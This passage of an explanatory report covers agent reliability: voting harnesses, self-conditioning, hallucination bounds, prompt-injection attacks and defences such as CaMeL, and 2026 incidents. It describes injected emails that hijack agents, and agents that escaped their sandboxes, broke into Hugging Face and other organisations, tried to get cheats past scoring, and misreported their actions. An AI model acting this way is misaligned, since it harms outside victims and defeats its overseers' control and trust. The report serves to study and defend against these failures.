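Now swap every vote. The wrong answer wins by k, and this mirrored sequence has probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). Whatever w is, the original sequence is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. Every way for the right answer to win has exactly one mirror image, so its total chance of winning is also (p / (1 − p))^k times that of the wrong answer. One of them eventually wins, so the right answer wins with probability

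1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

and the harness gets all n steps right with probability

P = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]^(−n)

With k = 1, which means no voting, the chance of a perfect run is pⁿ again. For the million-move puzzle with p = 0.99, it is practically zero for k = 2, about 34% for k = 3 and 99% for k = 4. If the model is right 99.9% of the time, which is closer to what Meyerson and colleagues measured, k = 3 gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run. A model that is right only 90% of the time would still have a 98% chance with k = 8.

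Without voting or any other correction, training would have to reduce the error rate to about 7 in 10 million per step for a 50% chance of a perfect run, and to about one in 100 million for a 99% chance. With k = 4 voting, a model that errs on one step in a hundred reaches the same 99% chance, using just over four samples per move on average.

The required lead also grows slowly as the task gets longer. At p = 0.99, each extra vote of lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead of only one more vote. The total number of calls therefore grows only a little faster than the number of steps.

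Voting works here only because the steps are small. If one call covered many moves, two answers would count as the same vote only if every move matched. According to the paper's cost formula, with p = 0.99, the run would be roughly 2.7 times as expensive with 100 moves per call and about 23,000 times as expensive with 1,000.

Better training makes voting more effective. Halving the model's error rate makes a wrong decision about eight times less likely when k = 3, because the formula raises (1 − p)/p to the power k. But a better model isn't always cheaper. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that the proprietary reasoning models they considered would have cost thousands of dollars more for the full run, even without errors, because their tokens cost more.

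### When samples share a mistake

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard and that samples of the same step fail independently. Meyerson and colleagues tested independence by running GPT-4.1 Mini twice on 10,000 random steps, and no step went wrong both times. At the error rates they report, each run would contain only on the order of ten mistakes. The test therefore shows that the model doesn't usually fail on the same steps, but it could easily miss a few unusually hard ones.

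Some errors in the full run were correlated. If errors were independent, Meyerson and colleagues would have expected the first two votes to both be wrong on at most one or two steps. This happened on many more steps when they kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding these suspect answers removed some of the correlated errors. They consider this the main benefit of discarding answers, because doing so barely changed the average error rate.

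Step 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other. The published samples include votes for two wrong answers as well as the right one. Both wrong answers moved disk 13 on top of disk 2, because the model had read that peg's list of disks from the wrong end. The harness counted them as different answers only because they recorded the resulting position differently, which luckily split the wrong votes between two candidates.

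Voting makes things worse when the model is more likely to give one particular wrong answer than the right one. If p is 0.4 and all wrong samples agree, a single sample is right 40% of the time, but the vote with k = 3 is right only 23% of the time, and a larger k lowers this further. Even a step with p = 0.6 would succeed only 77% of the time with k = 3, so one such step among a million easy ones would limit the whole run to a 77% chance of success.

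*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a mistake shared across samples. When prompted ten times for the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 every time, so no vote among those answers could have produced the correct answer, 1. More samples would not have solved this problem, but training did. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, spells out the word letter by letter and counts reliably.

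The other important condition is that the task was already divided into steps. The prompt supplied the strategy, each step had exactly one right answer, and the harness could match answers by exact comparison. Under these conditions, a few lines of ordinary code can solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test whether a model can execute a plan over many steps, not whether it can find one. A software repair doesn't come as a list of equal steps, and two good repairs rarely have the same text.

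One version of MAKER takes a first step towards removing this condition by having the model also propose how to divide the problem, with further calls voting on the proposals. When k was large enough, this version solved every multiplication problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. But multiplication also has one right answer and well-known ways to divide the work. MAKER is strong evidence that a harness can remove nearly all of a model's errors on small, well-defined steps, but it isn't evidence that most useful work can be divided into such steps.

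### How training lengthens a run

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula, pⁿ, to argue for training. They solve it for the number of steps H that a model completes with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% chance of finishing without an error, H is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. The last improvement adds only 0.09 percentage points of accuracy, which would hardly change the score on a benchmark of short questions, but it makes the run ten times longer. Results on short tasks can therefore understate progress on long ones.

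They then tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. The model received a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. In each turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct by turn 15. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the smaller ones already had all the knowledge the task required.

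Accuracy fell as the runs went on, so the assumption of a constant p was wrong. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the history in the prompt to control how many of the model's earlier answers were wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less often the model got turn 100 right, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion weights handled a long, correct history almost perfectly but still did worse when the history contained errors.

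Reasoning models didn't have this problem. With reasoning on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern in the text. Or leaving the reasoning from earlier turns out of the prompt may have helped the model approach each turn afresh. If the second explanation is right, the improvement came partly from the software that prepares the prompt.

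A harness can also reduce self-conditioning in models without trained reasoning. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the prompt, the models stayed accurate for longer. MAKER goes further and supplies only the previous move and the current position. Discarding earlier turns is safe when the current state contains everything the next step needs, but in the ARC-AGI-3 games GPT-6 Astra did much worse without its earlier reasoning.

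Prompting the models to check their earlier totals worked less well. It helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks used up the context window sooner. It made almost no difference for Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes during the check.

The effect also appears in tasks other than sums. Sinha and colleagues read a published collection of failed agent runs and estimated that something similar occurred in 20% of the failures on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These estimates depend on how they interpreted the runs, and an agent can repeat a failed action for other reasons.

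Training models to reason also let them do more in a single answer. Without a written chain of thought, even very large models couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers at once. With reasoning, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet with 432 and Grok 4 with 384. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its error rate would be about one in 10,000 per number. To have an even chance of finishing the million-move puzzle without voting, a model would need an error rate roughly 150 times lower. The two tasks differ and models have improved since GPT-5, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how far training has to go.

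Sinha and colleagues also tried voting, but it barely helped. At each turn they sampled several direct answers, without reasoning, from Gemma 3 12B and took the most common one, using about as many tokens in total as one chain of thought. Having the model write out its reasoning worked much better. Voting did work in MAKER, which had GPT-4.1 Mini work through the position in writing before each vote and removed the history that makes models repeat their errors. Voting needs samples that are usually right, and it can't replace the computation needed to produce them.

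### Whether training can remove errors altogether

All the errors so far are slips on tasks where the prompt contains everything the model needs. A model may also hallucinate an answer when asked for a fact it never learned. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that some of these errors follow from the way models are first trained, and their theorem puts a lower limit on how often they occur.

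Kalai and colleagues extended this result in 2025. It concerns base models, which have been trained only to predict a large collection of text. The proof compares writing a correct answer with the easier job of judging whether a given answer is correct. Any model that assigns probabilities to answers can be used as a judge, by accepting the answers whose probability is above a threshold. Suppose half the answers it judges come from the training text, which is assumed to be free of errors, and half are plausible errors picked at random. The model's own error rate is then at least

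2 × (its error rate as a judge) − V/E − δ

Here V is the largest number of valid answers to any question, and E is the smallest number of plausible wrong ones. For a birthday, there are two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so V/E is about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the answers above the threshold and how often those answers occur in real text. Ordinary text prediction tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by scaling those probabilities up or down.

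Birthdays also show how high the minimum error rate can be, because no pattern would let a model work out one person's birthday from another's. The proof uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of examples that appear exactly once in a collection approximates the chance that a new example will be one the collection doesn't contain. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a well-calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts correction terms, which lower the minimum to about 19% with a billion examples and about 8% with a million.

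The 2023 version is less general. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of its bound gives no information once the training collection is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements, although another form avoids this problem by adding an assumption.

The theorem applies to models that imitate text well, not to training in general. Kalai and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't make hallucinations inevitable in a finished product. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer what it covers and output "I don't know" to everything else, so it would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because it would abstain far more often than people do in the training text. Later training can move a language model toward the same behavior.

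Kalai and colleagues argue that the way researchers score models holds back such training. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine, including SWE-bench, mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward also favors guessing. It makes a lucky guess more likely, and it makes an honest "I don't know" less likely whenever another attempt in the same group succeeds.

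They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a model that is right with probability c, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if c is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, so guessing pays only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

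Abstaining prevents a false answer but doesn't finish the task. One abstention would halt a million-step run unless something outside the model took over. MAKER already handles this case, because its harness discards suspect answers and samples new ones, which is a form of imposed abstention. If the model lacks a fact, though, another sample won't help, and the harness has to look the fact up or pass the question to a person.

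### Reliability has risen more slowly than accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested whether more capable models have also become more dependable. Their group at Princeton borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into twelve measures:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs of the same task have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same.
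- Robustness is whether the agent still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rephrases the request.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and whether it is more confident when it is right.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks a rule, such as refunding the wrong amount, and how serious the result is.

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks, where p̂ is the share of successful runs on a task. With five runs per task, an agent scores 1 for five successes, 0.36 for four, and 0.04 for three. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because the measure is meant to be separate from ability. A user would also notice the difference between four and five successes. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each run has a 99.97% chance of solving a task at least once in five tries, but only a 33%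 chance of solving it all five times.

The researchers tested 15 models released over about two years, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents attempted 165 GAIA tasks and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, such as changing a flight booking. Each agent did every task five times, then again with rephrased instructions, faulty tools and altered formats. Where possible, they set the models to choose the most probable token every time. The runs still varied, because rounding in a server's calculations can depend on how many other requests it is handling.

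Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate improvement on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Recent models give more accurate confidence estimates and break fewer rules, which Rabanser and colleagues take as a sign that developers trained for these qualities. Consistency of outcomes remained low, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most models handled failing tools well, but they still differed widely in how well they handled rephrased requests.

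The definitions explain part of the gap. If a model goes from never solving a task to solving it in three runs out of five, it becomes more useful, but its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.04. Most models were also already near the maximum for handling tool failures and format changes, so these measures could raise the overall score only slightly. The finding suggests that accuracy gains don't automatically bring consistency, but it doesn't show that newer models are no more dependable on tasks they have mastered. GPT-6 Sol, for example, passed all ten of Jain's repeated runs without a harness.

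The conclusion still holds after a correction. Other researchers found a mistake in how an earlier version calculated consistency of outcomes, and the version published in 2026 fixes it. Liu and Han's reruns of coding agents also support the conclusion, because some outcomes changed from one attempt to the next.

Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness for each benchmark, so their results don't show how much voting or outside checks would have helped. On τ-bench, a harness could sample several proposals for a refund and carry one out only if they agree, but it couldn't issue the refund five times and keep the best attempt. Rabanser and colleagues also left out deliberate attacks, where agreement among samples may be weak evidence that an action is right because every sample is generated from input that includes the attacker's text.

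## Prompt injection: trained resistance or separation by design

A prompt injection is an instruction that someone plants in material an AI agent will read, so that the agent works for the attacker instead of its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a hypothetical example involving Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. The user asks the agent to summarise their unread emails. One email, sent by an attacker, contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. If the agent follows it, the agent sends out the documents even though the user only made an ordinary request for a summary.

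An attacker can target an agent without the user's password by planting instructions in text the agent reads. For an agent with a browser, that includes emails, calendar invitations, shared documents and any web page it visits. Developers can train the model to ignore planted instructions, or they can build the harness so that the agent can't carry them out.

### Why a model has no boundary between instructions and data

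David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains the cause in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Many early websites pasted whatever a visitor typed into an SQL command, so a visitor could type a command of their own and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

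A language model has no separate channel for data. The harness joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the emails into one sequence of tokens, and the model uses all of it to predict the next token. The harness can put markers around the emails, and David C notes that this makes attacks harder, but the markers are tokens too, and the model may ignore them. The harness also can't simply stop the emails from influencing the output, because a summary has to depend on their contents.

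David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into misusing its own. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they can only reduce the risk with a language model.

### Training a model to resist

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed training models to rank instructions by source. It compared language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program, even one from a stranger, with full privileges. Operating systems solved this problem by giving programs different levels of access. Similarly, when two instructions conflict, a model should follow the one from the more privileged source. For example, a user's request to summarize an email should take priority over an instruction inside the email.

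According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the original instruction hierarchy method had three levels. The researchers generated artificial conflicts between the levels, then trained GPT-3.5 with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human preferences. This training only makes the model less likely to violate the hierarchy, whereas an operating system enforces its levels of access.

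Newer training uses simulated attackers. For Atlas, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections, rewarding it for those that succeeded. Before settling on an attack, the attacker model can test it in a simulator that returns the target agent's full reasoning and actions, then revise the injection and try again. OpenAI trains the agent on the attacks that still work, so that it learns to ignore them and continue with the user's task.

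One attack found this way was an email that made the agent send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI used the attack to strengthen the agent's defences. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* introduced a stronger automated attacker trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other.

More attacks don't necessarily make better training data. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, each on the output of a different automated attack tool. One tool had found 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers tested both copies with three new attacks on 40 tasks where the original model was known to be weak. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger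 collection in 19 tasks and the other copy in 11.

Forty tasks is a small sample, but the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in two of the three other setups. The researchers think that many of its thousands of examples reworded the same few attack ideas.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson, such as abandoning its task whenever a document looks suspicious, which stops the attack but leaves the user without a summary. The same researchers' method, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new kinds of attack and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Their trained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86% for the original. Existing attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who could revise their attempts about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks. Researchers who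 adapt their attacks to a particular defence have defeated many published defences that did well against fixed sets of attacks.

### Success rates in 2026

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, runs public contests in which people try to hijack agents. It builds a benchmark from the attacks, which try to make agents steal data, destroy it or move money. Developers report the results in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. The usual measure is the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds:

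| Model | Who reported it | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | – | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan | – | 2.3% |

Anthropic's figures come from the Opus 5 system card, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). OpenAI's come from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The table isn't a ranking. Sol's two scores differ by seven points, probably because the companies used different attacks or settings. The Gemini score comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a newer public record whose changelog refers to version 2.0 of the benchmark.

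The tracker also shows how widely models differ. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks, about 40 times the rate for Gemini 4 Argon. These models differ in more than their safety training, but the best scores show a model can resist nearly all of a difficult set of attacks.

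OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red. Its indirect attacks, which arrive in outside content such as emails, succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol and 0.21% against Astra, an 18-fold improvement. But OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra, so this test partly measures resistance to a familiar attacker. Gray Swan's attacks are a better guide to how the training carries over to other attackers. Their success rate within 15 attempts was about a third as high against Astra as against Sol, which is still a large gain.

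Even how models rank can depend on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports rates of 3.32% and 2.94% on OpenAI's test for Terra and Luna, two other GPT-5.6 models. Both did slightly better than Sol on that test but worse than Sol on Gray Swan's benchmark.

The same model can also be much easier to hijack in one kind of work than in another. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts to hijack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed, even without extra safeguards. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

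Newer models have done much better in browsers. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments kept out of training, and VentureBeat reported a hijacking rate of 31% before safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5's browser agent in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample, that result would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. Attackers can also use scenarios that Anthropic didn't test.

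### Why a low rate isn't a guarantee

If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* calls a 1% success rate a meaningful risk, not a solved problem. An attacker can also spread attempts across many people. A message that works 0.2% of the time, sent to 10,000 people whose agents read their email, would hijack about 20 agents.

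Real prompt injection attempts aren't independent of one another. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on an older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% with ten and 99% with 100. One likely reason for the gap is that some situations are much easier to attack than others, so later attempts mostly succeed where an earlier one had already succeeded.

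Even when attacks succeed less often over repeated attempts than the formula predicts, an agent can have a serious weakness. Suppose an agent does ten kinds of task, and attacks succeed 10% of the time on one kind and never on the other nine, for an average of 1%. After 100 attempts on each kind, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded on the weak kind, but that is only one kind in ten, far below the 63% that the formula predicts from the average. An attacker who finds the weak kind can ignore the others. An attacker can also learn from each failure, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed.

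OpenAI compares prompt injection to the scams that people fall for, and companies employ people despite that risk. A low rate of successful attacks may be acceptable for an agent that can do little damage, but an agent that can send any file to anyone needs a much lower rate, because a single success can expose everything it can access.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), a team from Google and ETH Zurich, took the other approach in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Their system, CaMeL, uses two models and an interpreter (ordinary software that runs a program line by line). It doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack.

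The first model, the planner, receives the user's request but none of the emails, and writes a program to carry out the request. The second model, the reader, processes untrusted text but can't call any tools. The interpreter runs the planner's program, passes text to the reader when the program requires it, and records where every value came from. Before each action, it checks these records against a set of security rules.

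When the user asks for a summary of the unread emails, the planner might write a program like this one, simplified here:

`emails = get_unread_emails()`

`summary = reader("Summarise these emails", emails)`

`show_user(summary)`

The interpreter runs the first line, fetching the emails and labeling each with its sender. On the second line, the reader processes all of them, including the message about the tax documents. Suppose the attack works and the reader outputs a command to forward the documents. The interpreter stores this output as text under the name `summary`, and the third line displays it to the user, who gets a bad summary. The documents aren't sent, because no line in the program forwards anything and the planner finished writing the program before either model saw the attacker's message.

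Separating the models isn't enough when the task requires an action. Suppose the user says, "Send the contract to the address in Priya's last email." The program has to send a document, and the reader model has to extract the address from the email. An attacker who can alter or imitate Priya's email could supply a different address without changing the program.

The labels are needed to stop this kind of attack. The address carries a label showing that it came from an email, and the label stays attached if the program copies the address or combines it with other text. A rule might allow the harness to send a private document only to an address that the user typed or had already saved. The interpreter would then stop before sending and ask the user to approve the address. Like constrained decoding, this enforces a limit, though how well it protects the user depends on the rules.

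### What the separation costs

AgentDojo is a public benchmark of 97 everyday tasks for agents, such as handling email and making bookings. In the current version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. PIPETTE's training didn't reduce the number of ordinary tasks its agent completed, but it gave no security guarantee. The two experiments used different models, so only the change within each is informative.

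Somebody also has to write CaMeL's rules and keep them up to date. If the rule for sending documents is too loose, the contract can still go to the wrong person. If it's too strict, users get so many approval requests that they may start clicking "yes" without reading. Every new tool needs its own rules, and the people who write them have to foresee how an attacker might misuse the tool.

Some requests don't fit the design. If the user says, "Do whatever my manager's email asks," the planner can't write the program because it can't read the email. Letting the email determine the actions would remove the separation that protects the user. The bug-fixing agents described earlier have a similar problem, since each command depends on what the agent has just read in the code or test results.

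Tobin and Fulford's objection to fixed workflows applies only partly to CaMeL, because a model writes a new program for each request. The program still can't adapt freely to untrusted text, because an attacker would exploit that freedom.

CaMeL also doesn't ensure that the text it handles is true. In the first example, an attacker could get the reader to leave an important email out of the summary or report a false date for a meeting. The interpreter would correctly label the date as coming from an email, but the user might still act on it. Rules about permitted actions can't make the summary accurate, but training the reader to resist injection makes an accurate summary more likely.

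### Whether the problem can be solved

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams that target people. It said the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees difficult, but it expected to keep reducing the risk by repeatedly finding attacks and retraining. That month, David C wrote that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated the way SQL injection can be. He advised organisations to distrust any product that claims to stop it, and not to use a language model where they can't accept the remaining risk.

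The 2026 results are much better than those available when both made these statements, and The Decoder presented Opus 5's browser score as a possible solution. But David C's argument concerns the missing boundary inside the model, not how often attacks succeed. Further training has made failures rarer without creating that boundary. CaMeL doesn't create it either, but it adds a boundary for actions in the system around the model.

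David C therefore recommends designs that use ordinary software to limit what a system can do, and cites the paper by Debenedetti and colleagues as one of the first major publications on this approach. He also passes on a simpler rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger has no right to forward the user's files, so an agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to forward them either. This rule is easier to apply than CaMeL, but it blocks more tasks.

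### What products combine

By 2026 the large developers were combining trained models with other defences. Microsoft adds stricter instructions to the prompt, marks untrusted text and runs an attack detector, according to PYMNTS. It has also developed FIDES, which, like CaMeL, tracks where information comes from and limits how the system uses it. Anthropic combines a trained model with probes that detect injections and with Auto Mode, a feature of Claude Code. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny as saying that with all three, the attacks' success rate "drops to ~0".

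OpenAI trains its models against simulated attacks, monitors agents that use tools, and instructs them to get the user's approval before certain messages and purchases. In Codex, a second model reviews certain commands that would run outside the sandbox, and the harness blocks those the model flags as unsafe. OpenAI also advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites when a task doesn't require an account and give it narrow requests.

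These layers can fail in different ways. An instruction to ask for approval is part of the prompt, so an attack that takes control of the model may also make it ignore that instruction. A second model can catch what the first one misses, but an attacker may mislead both. A sandbox, a missing permission or a logged-out account still limits what the agent can do even if every model has been misled.

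Detectors that block attacks can also keep an agent from completing its tasks. Help Net Security reports that in one test with Qwen3-4B, PromptGuard, which discards any document it flags, blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE. But it also discarded information the agent needed, and the agent completed only 16.19% of the users' tasks while under attack. For the email summary, a simpler protection is to let the agent read messages but give it no tool that can send anything out.

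## Agents that exceeded their authorised scope in 2026

In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' systems and, unlike in prompt injection, no attacker was involved. The agents had exceeded their authorised scope, meaning the systems, data and actions that their task and permissions covered. Both companies relied on training to keep the models within that scope and on software to contain them if they left it, but in these incidents both safeguards failed.

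### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to recover a hidden answer. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents set up a shared message board inside the company's infrastructure, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Most of the activity came from a research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never meant to release.

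Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it.

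Those days of work couldn't have raised their scores. The published version of ExploitGym checks whether an agent found the answer in the intended way, and agents had read about this check online. OpenAI's version lacked it, so most of the agents already had what they needed for full marks.

Training had failed to make the agents willing to stop. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Training had also made matters worse. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that it had rewarded attempts to probe the testing environment, which became more common as the run went on. If a task has no honest solution, a model can score only by cheating, and any training method that rewards only the result will reinforce the cheating.

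The reasoning that OpenAI published in August shows that at least some of the models recognised a boundary but didn't reliably respect it. One agent described the attack in its chain of thought as "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Another paused because its instructions didn't cover real systems, then went ahead when a different agent posted permission on the message board. Others refused to take part. Fortune (2026) had suggested in July that the models may not have considered the work cheating at all.

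Containment failed because the sandboxes depended on a shared internal service with previously unknown flaws. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI's security team repaired the service and the evaluations resumed. The people in charge of the repair didn't realise that agents had been using the service to communicate, although another team had seen signs of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

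Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI to the agents. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked. OpenAI had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitor would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is generous, because OpenAI had by then used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor.

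OpenAI also measured the effect of adding the missing harness. With ChatGPT's system prompt and harness, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. This is one of the largest harness effects in the dispute, though it comes from OpenAI's own test. The test measured how often the model attacks the infrastructure, not whether the harness blocks attacks, and a better prompt could account for much of the drop.

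### Misconfigured tests and an escape during training

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security evaluations, some as early as April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

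Here the containment was faulty before the agents did anything. A security evaluation requires a model to attack, so if its configuration leaves real systems within reach, the only remaining protection is the model's ability to notice that a target is real and stop. Training hadn't made the models reliable at this. No alarm came early enough to prevent a third break-in, and the public disclosure came about three months after the first break-in.

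The September event was smaller. An OpenAI agent in a training run that should have had no internet access used a configuration error to get limited access and sent a query to another company's public chatbot. OpenAI had tightened its networks after July and had started training models to stay within their original permissions, but neither measure prevented this. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that this time OpenAI found the problem itself, before an outside victim did, and then paused training of its most advanced models.

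### Whether newer models stay in scope

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. If those runs were a random sample, the true rate would probably be between 4.5% and 14.5%. This shows that such actions aren't extremely rare, but a single rate can't show whether models are improving.

A second AISI test compared GPT-5.6 Sol with a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's filters against dangerous hacking switched off. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs, and Sol did so in 6.3%. Nobody had requested the attacks, and the targets were outside the task.

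Astra completed attacks in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, but the difference may reflect Astra's greater skill rather than less restraint. If both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, these rates would mean that Sol succeeded in about a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all of them. In that case, training would have made each lapse far more dangerous without changing the models' restraint. Astra is also much better than Sol at resisting prompt injection, so an improvement in one kind of security doesn't guarantee an improvement in another.

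In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken and worse at what OpenAI calls scope authorisation. It would push ahead without asking the user's permission and sometimes use outside tools even when this might be unsafe. GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model involved in the September escape.

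OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, which suggests that it thinks training can correct the fault. The cancellation shows that OpenAI's tests can catch a regression before release. But the regression is evidence that a new generation won't necessarily stay in scope better than the last without special effort.

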